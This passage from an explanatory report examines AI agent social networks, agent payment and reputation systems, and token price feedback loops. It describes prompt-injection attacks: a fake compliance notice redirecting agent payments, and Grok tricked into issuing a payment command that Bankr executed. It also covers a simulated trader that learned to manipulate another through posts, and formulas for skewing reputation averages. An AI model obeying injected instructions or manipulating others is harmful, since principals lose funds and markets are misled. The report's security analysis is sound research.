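The researchers also looked for leaders using PageRank, a method that ranks agents highly if other highly ranked agents reply to them. A few agents stood out on any given day, but which ones kept changing. They also posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew comments, and only one received references to accounts or posts that existed.

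Studies of conversations on Moltbook find little exchange between agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 93.5 percent of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply. More than a third of messages were exact duplicates of others, and seven templates, some of them advertising tokens, made up 16 percent of the total. An agent that took the number of similar messages as a sign of agreement would have been misled. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, describe the comments as parallel monologues, with 93 percent responding independently to the post.

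*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that, over 40 days, 91 percent of authors never returned to their own threads and 97 percent of comments received no upvotes. Voting hardly filtered anything out, since only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Leaked credentials and discussions of how to attack computers stayed up. When spam did disappear, it was mainly because the company running the site had acted. Chen and colleagues counted 57,093 deleted posts, most of them from automated schemes to create tokens.

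The strongest influence on Moltbook agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues found was the site itself. The agents regularly download a checklist from its server and carry out the steps. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the operator made it an explicit step, whereas new limits on posting changed behaviour immediately. When many agents on Moltbook act alike, they may therefore be following the same checklist rather than persuading one another.

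Some evidence suggests that agents do respond to one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. Early hostile posts in a thread were followed by more conflict in later replies. These findings need not contradict Li and colleagues, because an agent can post more often without changing its subject, or join a quarrel and then return to its usual topics. The conflict may also arise because a heated subject provokes each agent separately. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that a link between replies is only an association and doesn't show why an agent replied as it did.

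Votes may be the weakest part of the amplification loop on Moltbook. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a discussion ten times as large drew only about six times as many upvotes (a scaling exponent of about 0.78), whereas upvotes on Reddit grow roughly in proportion to discussion size. People don't always follow earlier votes either. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which one upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely, but *Good Question!* (2026), which covered 22,856 questions on a question-and-answer site, found that a randomly assigned upvote attracted no additional upvotes over four weeks.

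The Moltbook studies make it less likely that large pile-ons often start by themselves, but they are weaker evidence that a deliberate smear would fail. None of the studies tested whether agents accept a false statement, and an agent could endorse an accusation in one comment without changing the subjects it normally posts about. The two platforms also differed. Microsoft's agents had scores that affected their access to tools, and an attacker was working to keep the thread active, while most authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads. A community designed to hold its agents' attention and reward their votes would probably be both more useful than Moltbook and easier to manipulate.

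### Warnings that spread

Not all of the influence that Microsoft Research observed was harmful. It included the warnings and the privacy manifesto mentioned earlier. One of the agents that posted warnings had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. The manifesto's author drew its advice from a forum discussion that the researchers' own attacks had prompted. Some newer agents picked up the advice before anyone had attacked them.

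A norm such as "Don't share your principal's messages with strangers" can be useful even if every agent copied it from the same post, but copying an accusation does not make it more credible. Agents that adopt advice because it is popular could also adopt bad advice, such as a rule to trust anyone who claims to be an auditor. Microsoft Research therefore also recommends training models to stay sceptical of claims that many peers repeat, and checking whether apparently separate accounts are independent.

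## Identity, reputation and payment between unknown agents

When an agent buys from a stranger, one person may control all the accounts that vouch for the seller, just as on a forum. If the buyer trusts the wrong seller, it usually can't get its money back. Suppose the trading agent from the earlier example wants a risk report on the token before buying more of it, and an agent it has never dealt with offers one for five cents.

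### One purchase, from search to review

The buyer searches a public ERC-8004 registry, finds the seller's entry and opens the linked file, which gives a web address for orders. The buyer then looks up the ratings other agents have given the seller.

The buyer pays for the report using the x402 protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes the three messages in version 2. The seller's server first answers the buyer's request with code 402 and its payment terms, including the amount, the token and the address to pay. The buyer's software signs an authorisation and repeats the request. The server then confirms that the payment has settled and sends the report.

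The authorisation specifies the payer, recipient, amount and validity period. It also contains a one-time number, so nobody can submit it twice. The facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. After delivery, the buyer can post a rating.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone registered this agent | That the agent works, or does what its file claims |
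| Identity check | A particular address owns the entry | Which person or company is behind the address |
| Reputation check | Certain addresses posted certain scores | That the reviewers are separate parties or ever used the seller |
| Payment | The buyer's key authorised this amount to this address | That the address is the seller's, or that the seller will deliver |
| Delivery | The server returned something | That the report is correct, or safe to read |
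| Feedback | The buyer's address posted a score | That the score is honest |

Base's *call a paid service*, a guide for developers, warns that the payment software "automates payment negotiation, not trust" and advises them to treat whatever the seller returns as untrusted. For example, a risk report sold for five cents can contain a prompt injection, which gives an attacker a cheap way to send instructions to an agent with a wallet.

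Escrow gives the buyer more protection. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, a contract holds the payment until the seller finishes the job, and refunds it if the job fails or expires. An evaluator may check the work before the contract releases the payment. Someone still has to judge the quality of the risk report, and that could easily cost more than five cents.

### The three ERC-8004 registries

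ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token that represents ownership of the entry. The token points to a file, usually kept off the blockchain, with the agent's name, description and services. The registry also records a payout wallet, which the owner can change only with a signature from the new wallet. Selling the entry clears the payout wallet, but ratings attach to the agent's number, so they presumably pass to the new owner.

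Each feedback record in the Reputation Registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a score and two free-text tags that describe what the score measures. The score is stored as a whole number and a number of decimal places, so 9,500 with two decimal places means 95. A record can also point to a separate file with details of the task or proof of payment. Reviewers can mark their feedback as revoked but can't delete it, and anyone can add a reply.

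The standard deliberately sets no scale for scores, so a score may be a rating out of 5 or 100, a yes or no, a response time or revenue in dollars. On Base, 730 records with scores above 100 were revenue figures. A buyer that averaged every score would mix customers' opinions with sellers' income.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat a computation, putting up a deposit it can lose if its verdict is wrong, or it might rely on trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. This registry comes closest to showing that a seller delivered what it promised. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working deployment on the three blockchains it studied, so buyers there could rely only on identities and reviews.

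### What 173,473 registrations amount to

That study, from June 2026, covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. The last row below shows its median cost per review multiplied by 1,000.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
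| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

The study's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the study counted any agent with a valid file that declared at least one service. The share of agents that would have answered an order may therefore be even lower.

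Many of the other entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no file. On BNB Smart Chain, more than half of the agents shared one description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". These placeholders need not be fraudulent, because people reserve names before they have anything to offer, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are offering services. *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 by October 2026, and there is little reason to think that figure is a better measure.

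### Reviewers with a common funder

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, so someone has to send it some. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. It flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same account, including cases where that account had funded reviewers on different blockchains.

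As with the x402 wallets that Ling and colleagues grouped in a similar way, a shared funder doesn't prove shared control, and a careful operator can escape notice by funding each wallet separately. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but customers of an exchange that pays from an ordinary account would still look like one group. The percentages therefore measure the share of reviewers with a common funder, which probably differs from the share of fake reviewers.

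The behaviour of the largest groups of wallets is much stronger evidence that the reviewers were not independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder posted 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

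It is less clear whether they were trying to deceive anyone. The most common score from the group on BNB Smart Chain was 70, which seems too low for promoting a seller. Among agents there that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 9 points. An automated rating service or a test script could produce this pattern. The pattern on Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion, because flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 for agents that had a valid file and listed a service. In either case, a buyer that counted the reviews as separate opinions would be badly wrong, as would an agent that counted copied forum posts that way.

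On each chain, at least 98.7 percent of feedback records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Some of the rest may have paid from another wallet or tried a free service, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The registry doesn't check proofs of payment, so their presence didn't help identify genuine reviews. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6 percent of reviews with a proof, the same share as for reviews without one.

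### The price of a false reputation

Posting 1,000 reviews on Base costs 2.70 dollars, which is hardly a deterrent. This excludes the small expense of creating and funding separate wallets, but an attacker may not need many because the registry accepts repeated reviews from one address. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

The registry does forbid an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

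An attacker often needs just one review. If a seller has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single score of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. With ten reviews averaging 60 and a target of 90, the score is 11 × 90 − 10 × 60 = 390. The registry would accept it, since it allows values up to 10³⁸. The same trick works in reverse against a rival. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

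If the buyer ignores scores above 100, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect scores, rounded up. In the example this is 10 × 30 / 10 = 30 reviews, which cost about 8 cents on Base or 1.65 dollars on Ethereum. Most agents have so few reviews that it takes far less. On all three chains, one perfect score was enough to lift the median agent to 90.

The standard's designers anticipated part of this problem. They warn against averaging everyone's feedback, and the registry's summary function requires the buyer to name the reviewers whose feedback it wants to include. This helps a buyer that already knows which reviewers to trust, but a newcomer doesn't know, and the services that would rate reviewers for it do not yet exist.

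There was also little to steal. Among agents on Base with traceable x402 income, the median had received 70 cents, which is 259 times the price of a false review but too little to justify much effort. The study doesn't establish whether any buyer lost money because of a false rating.

Recommended changes include using medians instead of averages, requiring proof of payment, and making influential reviewers put down a deposit. A median would limit the effect of a single extreme score, though someone could still outvote three honest reviewers of an agent for a few cents. Proof of payment would help less than it seems, because a seller can pay itself from a second wallet and keep the money. Each change would make false reviews more expensive, but buyers would still be relying on reviews from strangers.

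### Limiting trust by honest links

AgentValve, a protocol that researchers from Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs proposed in October 2026, uses relationships between agents to determine which payments can go through. Every link between two agents has a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent is willing to risk on the other. A payment goes through only if links leading from the buyer to the seller can support the full amount. The money itself goes directly to the seller.

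In the network below, A and C are honest. B is a fraudster who also controls B1, B2 and B3.

```
  A ----10----> B ----1,000----> B1
  |             ^ \---1,000----> B2
 25             |  \--1,000----> B3
  v             |
  C ----10------+
```

If A wants to pay B1 15 dollars, the protocol can count 10 through the direct link from A to B and 5 through C. It reserves those amounts until A gives feedback, which leaves only 5 dollars of capacity from the honest side to the fraudster's side. A and C therefore can't put more than another 5 dollars at risk, whether they buy next from B, B1, B2 or B3.

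Every route from an honest agent to the fraudster must cross one of the two links with a capacity of 10. The most that A and C can have at risk at any one moment is therefore

10 + 10 = 20 dollars.

B can create a thousand more accounts and give each a link worth a million. None of those links starts from A or C, so the total stays at 20. If a system instead allowed every well-reviewed account 20 dollars, the thousand new accounts would add 20,000 dollars to what honest buyers could lose.

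Good feedback releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, with capacity equal to the payment. Neutral feedback, or no feedback by the deadline, releases the reserved capacity without adding a link. Bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity, so a fraudster who keeps cheating loses access to honest buyers.

This limits the amount at risk at one time, but not the total loss over a longer period. A fraudster could deliver good reports for months, collect larger links from satisfied buyers, and then cheat them all. If buyers don't notice before the deadline that a risk report is worthless, the protocol restores the capacity and the seller can cheat again.

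### AgentValve's tests and what newcomers pay

The researchers tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 false accounts, using one network derived from Ethereum transfers and another that they constructed. Under two simpler policies, one based on the number of positive reviews and the other on their value, the amount that honest agents could lose grew in proportion to the number of false accounts. Under AgentValve, that amount didn't change. This result follows from the protocol's design, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype applies its rule correctly.

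Malicious buyers can also destroy links between honest agents by leaving bad feedback. They can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity for each dollar they have paid to honest sellers, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a route. With *H* set to 16, the worst case was 15 dollars, but the average for five simulated attackers on the Ethereum network never exceeded 3.6 dollars.

AgentValve also rejects many honest payments when the network is sparse. In 100 simulated payments of up to about 12 dollars on the Ethereum network, it rejected half, even with generous limits on routes. In 44 cases, no route could have carried the payment. A constructed network of 8,192 well-connected agents could support nearly every payment. The protocol would therefore work worst in a young market, where buyers know the fewest sellers and most need help.

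Authorising a payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Positive feedback adds another 1.5 to 7 cents. These fees are small for a 50-dollar purchase but would probably exceed the price of a five-cent report. A cheaper blockchain should reduce them.

A new seller gets its first link from a "TrustRoot", one of a set of agents that the protocol assumes to be honest, and must pay a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. To accept 20 dollars in orders at once, it must first pay 20 dollars. The fee prevents a fraudster from profiting just by joining, cheating once and leaving, but it also makes it hard for an honest seller with no money to start. A TrustRoot can support a new buyer's first purchase without charging this fee.

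Someone also has to choose the TrustRoots. If a TrustRoot is dishonest or careless, the calculation above no longer holds, because the protocol counts that TrustRoot's links as coming from the honest side.

### Paying the wrong account

Choosing a good seller doesn't help a buyer if the payment goes to someone else. In July 2026, *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a researcher at Ariel University in Israel had found 33 flaws in three systems through which agents buy services. The primary source, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), covers CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents framework and version 0.2.0 of AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments.

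The most relevant flaw is that a platform may accept a payment address from a remote service without checking whom it belongs to. The agent can then choose the right seller and agree on the right price, but receive a thief's address from the platform. A more capable model doesn't help, because the signature is valid and the records look normal.

Louck calls such flaws structural and says that attacks exploiting them succeed every time, whichever model the agent uses. This claim assumes that the conditions for an attack are already in place, so it doesn't measure how often thieves succeed. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running software, but established most of those in the other two systems by analysing their code.

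One attack's success depended on the model. A false compliance notice in a service's description told agents to send payments to the attacker's address. In 1,440 trials with eight models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always followed the notice, GPT-4o followed it 68 percent of the time, and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, never did. Louck opens the paper with this attack as an example of a structural flaw, which is confusing because the platform always delivered the notice, but whether agents followed it varied by model.

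Few of the flaws appear to have been fixed at the time. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS fixed one of its eleven flaws, which involved simultaneous requests against one budget, but left the payment address unverified. Louck notified all three developers on 6 July. Writing at the end of that month, Antipov mentioned no fixes from Fetch.ai or Google.

Louck built a filter that sits between agents and services and ties each payment address to a verified identity. In tests, it stopped four of the five types of structural attack but could only warn about the fifth, in which secrets leak through logs and web addresses. For direct payments, a buyer could also check that the address in a seller's x402 terms matches the seller's payout wallet in the ERC-8004 registry. This check would not work under the Agent Commerce Protocol, where buyers pay a shared escrow contract. In the data behind *Can Trustless Agents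 Be Trusted?*, the addresses to which that contract forwarded money never matched the sellers' registered wallets.

### Flaws in the x402 software

The seller sets the terms of an x402 payment, so the buyer's software has to decide whether to accept them. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) reports that the standard software previously did not check whether the amount was acceptable. The report is based on a 22 October 2026 post by the security firm V12, which examined the code and ran local tests. V12 found 25 flaws and rated three critical.

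- The buyer's software accepted the first payment option a seller offered and had no default spending limit. A dishonest seller could ask for the wallet's whole balance of a supported token. This worked only if the agent signed payments automatically and its developer had not set a limit.
- One version of the facilitator software, for payments on the Solana blockchain, could mistake permission to spend tokens for an actual transfer. A seller could then deliver without being paid.
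- A dishonest server could get an agent to sign a login message for a different website. V12 produced such a signature but did not take over a real account.

The x402 Foundation, which maintains the software, fixed all three in releases dated 18 August. By default, the software now limits each payment to one dollar and allows only recognised dollar stablecoins. A seller could still charge up to a dollar for a five-cent report, or charge repeatedly. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) describes a similar gap in another company's wallet controls, which limit single payments but not sequences of them.

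Antipov (2026) writes in *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* that V12 reported the three critical flaws and 13 serious ones on 12 August, and nine lesser ones on 9 September. Antipov confirms fixes only for the three critical flaws.

Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks that used these flaws. But agents running older versions remain exposed, and their developers may not know it. The foundation didn't label the changes as security fixes or publish an advisory, and The Hacker News found that two common tools for checking software therefore gave no warning about the old versions. The project had handled another flaw in Solana payments better earlier in the year. GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026) records a public notice about that flaw in March.

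A flaw in one facilitator can affect many services at once. Four Pillars' *centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* summarises an academic study that found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 15 major facilitators. Possible attacks included taking goods without paying and stealing assets. Operators have fixed some of the vulnerabilities and are working on the rest.

People have already lost money in projects built around x402. Whale Alert's *GoPlus flags critical vulnerabilities in many x402-based tokens* (2025) relays a report from the security firm GoPlus that an attack on 28 October 2025 took USDC from more than 200 wallets. GoPlus blamed faults in tokens that other developers had built on x402, such as functions that let an owner withdraw users' funds. Even a sound payment protocol would not have protected those users, because they had given a badly written contract access to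 their money.

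## How community posts and token prices drive each other

A claim about a token can spread through votes and comments, as an accusation against an agent can, but it can also move the token's price, which may then look like proof of the claim. Suppose an agent posts that a token will do well, and other agents buy it in response, raising the price. Agents can then post about the rise, and those posts may convince agents that ignored the first one.

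Human investors know the loop between posts and prices well from pump and dump schemes, in which someone who owns an asset makes false claims to raise its price and then sells. Agents could repeat this loop faster, and it could work even if none of them lied.

### How the loop grows and what breaks it

Suppose each dollar of buying leads to posts that prompt *g* dollars of further buying. The loop dies out if *g* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as with a worm's reproduction number.

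Take the automated market maker from the earlier example, which holds 100,000 stablecoins and 1,000,000 tokens at a price of 10 cents. An agent spends 1,000 dollars on tokens and posts about it. If *g* is 0.8, total buying approaches

1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000 dollars,

and the price settles at about 11 cents. If *g* is 1.2, ten rounds bring in about 26,000 dollars and the price reaches 15.9 cents.

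If the first agent sells at that point, it receives about 1,550 dollars for tokens that cost it 1,000. If everyone else then sells too, they lose about 550 dollars in total, so, ignoring fees, the first agent's profit comes entirely from the later buyers' losses.

Several things can break the loop. If every principal sets a limit of 12 cents, as in the earlier example, the agents stop buying in the sixth round. They also stop when their budgets run out. A larger pool helps too, because the price moves less and agents have less to post about. With ten times as much of both assets in the pool, the same 26,000 dollars would raise the price by only about 5 percent. Holders may also sell to take profits, which can start the loop in the other direction, with each price fall prompting gloomy posts and more sales.

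An agent can also protect itself by counting a post and the price rise it caused as one piece of evidence. This is hard because a price doesn't show why people bought.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The best-known early case involved Truth Terminal, the agent whose posts had won it a grant from Marc Andreessen. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how its posts on X inspired an anonymous person to create the token Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. GOAT was a memecoin, a token named after a joke or an event, whose value depends largely on how much attention it gets. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and crypto traders promoted and bought it. Its market value passed 500 million dollars in just over a week.

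Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so it can grow by far more than people spend. In the example above, if only the million tokens in the pool exist, 26,000 dollars of buying adds about 59,000 dollars to the market value. So the 500 million doesn't mean that people invested that much, or that holders could have sold their tokens for that much.

Truth Terminal supplied the idea for the GOAT token and endorsed it, but a person issued the token and a community of human investors spread the excitement. GOAT is good evidence that an agent's posts can start a feedback loop between posts and prices, but much weaker evidence that agents can keep one going among themselves.

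### Grok, Bankr and DRB

In March 2025, software also issued the token. Grok, a chatbot from xAI, answers users who mention it on X. Bankr is an agent that creates tokens and manages crypto wallets for people who write to it there. On 7 March, a user asked Grok to suggest a name and trading symbol for a token that Bankr would create. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, Grok proposed the name DebtReliefBot and the symbol DRB.

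Bankr issued DRB through a service called Clanker. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) explains that a user can create a token with Clanker just by posting a name and a description. Clanker then automatically sets up a pool where people can trade the token for ether, so turning a suggestion into a tradable token can take very little work.

Accounts differ on who ordered the deployment of the DRB token. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that a user deployed it after Grok had named it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) attributes 17 tokens, including DRB, to Grok's own interactions with Bankr. Bankr's developers then stopped it from responding to Grok, which suggests that Bankr had been treating at least some of Grok's replies as commands.

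The price of DRB seemed to follow what Grok posted. The Chinese-language news site BlockTempo reports that the token's market value stayed between 1 and 2.5 million dollars until 9 March, when Grok called DRB the first token it had proposed. The value jumped to 16.7 million, then fell by more than 64 percent. It rose to 15.7 million after Grok posted about the token again, and by 13 March it had exceeded 30 million.

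The two rises after the two posts suggest that the posts had an effect, but Bankr was also attracting attention at the time, and there is no similar token that Grok ignored to compare with DRB. The influence probably ran in both directions, because traders were coaxing Grok into naming more tokens. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* also credits DRB with a 37 percent rise in users linking wallets to their accounts on Farcaster, a social network. That attribution is doubtful because the paper dates the launch to 17 March, ten days after Grok's reply.

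On 4 May 2026, an attacker exploited the link between the two agents by getting Grok to repeat a disguised payment instruction on X, which Bankr carried out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that 3 billion DRB, worth between 150,000 and 200,000 dollars, left a wallet tied to Grok's account. The recipient soon sold the tokens, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*.

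According to Bankr's founder, cited in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, only Grok's X account controlled the wallet. Nobody at xAI administered it. A public reply from Grok could therefore also be a payment order to Bankr. The block that Bankr's developers had introduced in 2025 evidently no longer prevented this. Bankr says it has recovered about 80 percent of the funds, while the rest remains in dispute.

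### Who drove up the price of MOLT

A memecoin called MOLT appeared on the Base blockchain alongside Moltbook in January 2026. It rose by more than 1,800 percent in 24 hours. NDTV's *Moltbook Chaos Fuels 7,000% Surge In AI-Linked Memecoin* gives a much larger figure, apparently for a longer period. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting price, because a new memecoin usually costs almost nothing.

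The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports more than 100 million dollars of trading in the first 24 hours. The market value of the MOLT token peaked at 93 million dollars, then fell by 75 percent, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*. It was 25.7 million dollars on 3 February. Neither outlet could confirm that Moltbook's team was involved with the token.

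People with large audiences helped promote the token. Its price rose faster after Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. Base's official account posted about the token's debut, and the crypto billionaire Justin Sun appeared to support it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the buying came from agents.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence about who was behind the posts on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas one that a person keeps prompting should not. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a result above 1.0 as human-influenced.

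Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced the first cryptocurrency promotion on the site to an agent with irregular timing. Such promotion was about 2.5 times less common after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

The method is only a rough guide, because an agent may post irregularly when it finds little to respond to, and a person can write a spam script that runs on a perfect schedule. Li also gives conflicting accounts of what happened after the shutdown, which was the main test of the method. In one, human-influenced agents returned first because their owners were paying attention, while in the other, autonomous agents resumed before people did. Other evidence does suggest human involvement, though. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and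 colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which activity on the site peaked during North American and European business hours.

People therefore seem to have bought MOLT mostly because of a story about agents. This matters to a principal whose agent trades on "what agents are saying", since many of the posts it reads may come from people who hold the token.

### Minting tokens by posting

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from Moltbook's first 61 days. Token operations, rather than recommendations or conversation, made up 62.8 percent of the posts. Most of these operations followed MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers adapted from a similar one on Bitcoin.

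To mint a token means to create new units of it and assign them to someone. With MBC-20, an agent does this by publishing a post such as

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

which names the protocol, the operation, the token and the amount. Before this, somebody has to publish a "deploy" post that creates the token and caps its supply. A program outside Moltbook reads the posts and credits 100 CLAW to the agent. The agent can then use a "link" post to connect its account to a wallet on Base and claim the units as ordinary blockchain tokens. A fourth kind of post transfers tokens between wallets.

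Unlike an ordinary forum post, this one therefore serves as a ledger entry, and the agent does not need anyone to read it.

| | Token operations | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,378,864 | 815,779 |
| Median length | 78 characters | 630 characters |
| Posts with at least one comment | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 1.33 | 11.54 |
| Agents that posted only this kind | 109,959 | 56,417 |

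Only 3.6 percent of agents took part in both. Ayan separated the two kinds of posts with a filter. It may have misclassified some posts that discuss MBC-20 in ordinary language, but far too few to explain these differences.

Counting posts therefore greatly overstates how much agents talked to one another. On 9 February, the busiest day, agents published 371,221 posts, and 96 percent of them were token operations. A trading agent that measured enthusiasm for CLAW by the number of posts mentioning it would have registered a surge of interest, when agents were mostly claiming units of the token for themselves.

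Comment counts are hardly more reliable. Ayan found that 0.16 percent of posts attracted more than half of all comments, mainly short, formulaic replies from a few bots. In Li's data, four accounts wrote nearly a third of about 406,000 comments, almost all on one day. Brach and colleagues found that posts in Moltbook's financial communities drew more comments than usual. The community for the stablecoin USDC had 17.2 comments per post, against a median of 4.0 across communities. They attribute the higher counts largely to spam and self-advertising.

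Higher token prices plausibly led owners to have their agents mint more, which would complete the loop, but Ayan's data cover posts and comments, not prices or trades. Among agents that both minted and conversed and were active for at least a week, 59 percent shifted towards conversation over time and 19 percent towards minting. This could be because rewards for minting fell or because owners found other uses for their agents.

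### A trader that learned what to post

Simulations can show whether software could exploit such a loop without a person directing it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 survey of trading agents, describes a trader that learned to manipulate another through its posts and raised its profit by about 50 percent. The original experiment is in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025).

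Byrd's simulated market replayed real orders from the Nasdaq exchange for eight stocks and one fund. The first trader learned by trial and error, with the percentage change in its portfolio's value as its reward. About every 30 seconds, it chose one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another, between −1 and 1, for the mood of a post. The software turned the second number into words such as "extremely negative", and a small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote a post in that mood. Nobody told the trader to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what the two numbers meant.

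The second trader followed a fixed rule. About once a minute, it sampled recent posts and used a program to label each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It added up the confidences for each label and acted on the label with the largest total. For example, two positive posts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 would outweigh one negative post at 0.95, so the trader would buy.

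Byrd ran 180 trials in which the first trader could only trade and 180 in which it could also post. These are the average daily results across the nine securities.

| | First trader, which learns | Second trader, which follows posts |
|---|---|---|
| First trader only trades | $533 profit | $17 loss |
| First trader also posts | $803 profit | $20 loss |

The first trader's profit rose by 50 percent, or $270, while the second trader's losses grew by 14 percent, or less than $3. Most of the extra profit must therefore have come from somewhere other than the second trader. The second trader's orders may have moved prices in a way that let the first trader profit from the replayed orders of other investors, who could not react.

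The difference of around 200 dollars may also be partly luck, because results varied so much between trials that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance if the trials are independent. The trials shared the same five trading days, though, which may make the comparison more reliable than this suggests. Byrd infers the manipulation from the profits and does not say how often the second trader saw the first one's posts, which were a small fraction of the feed.

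The first trader also had an unrealistic advantage, because Byrd tested it on the same hour of market data it had trained on. When it traded alone, its average profit was more than 500 dollars on familiar data but only about 20 dollars on a later part of the same day. The second trader could not learn to distrust the feed. The experiment is good evidence that a trader could learn to manipulate without being told to, but the 50 percent is not a forecast for real markets.

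Fake news can also influence trading agents that use language models to read the news. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a system that writes fake financial news and improves it based on how a trading agent reacts. About 69 percent of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7 percent changed the trade.

### A bubble among simulated investors

Byrd's experiment had one manipulator and one victim. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a whole market with 100 investors, all running on GPT-4o. It based the investors' habits on those of real users of a Chinese investment site. For example, some sold winning investments too early and held on to losing ones. Over five simulated months, the investors traded ten stock indexes, read news and discussed the market on a forum. The forum showed each investor recent, popular posts from others who traded in similar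 ways.

After each simulated day, GPT-4o scored each investor's optimism. Optimism led to buying, which raised prices and made the investors more confident. Although no one had programmed a bubble into the simulation, prices moved further from what the companies' finances could support, until they fell sharply.

Optimism and prices rose and fell together, but this alone does not show that optimism drove prices. One of the five parts averaged into the optimism score was the investor's view of short-term market trends, so a price rise would tend to increase the score even if posts had no effect.

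A second experiment gives stronger evidence that information drove the trading. The researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent them to the best-connected investors. The ratio of selling to buying rose from about 0.5 to 1.0, and prices fell sharply compared with a market that received the normal news. But the rumours both replaced real news and spread through the forum, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from investors persuading one another.

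Yang and colleagues later ran the market with 1,000 investors and saw similar overall price movements, which suggests that the behaviour does not depend on the group being small. It may depend on the investors' design, though. They were designed to imitate people, including their biases, whereas a principal who sends an agent to trade usually wants it to avoid those biases.

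## What happens when trading agents act alike

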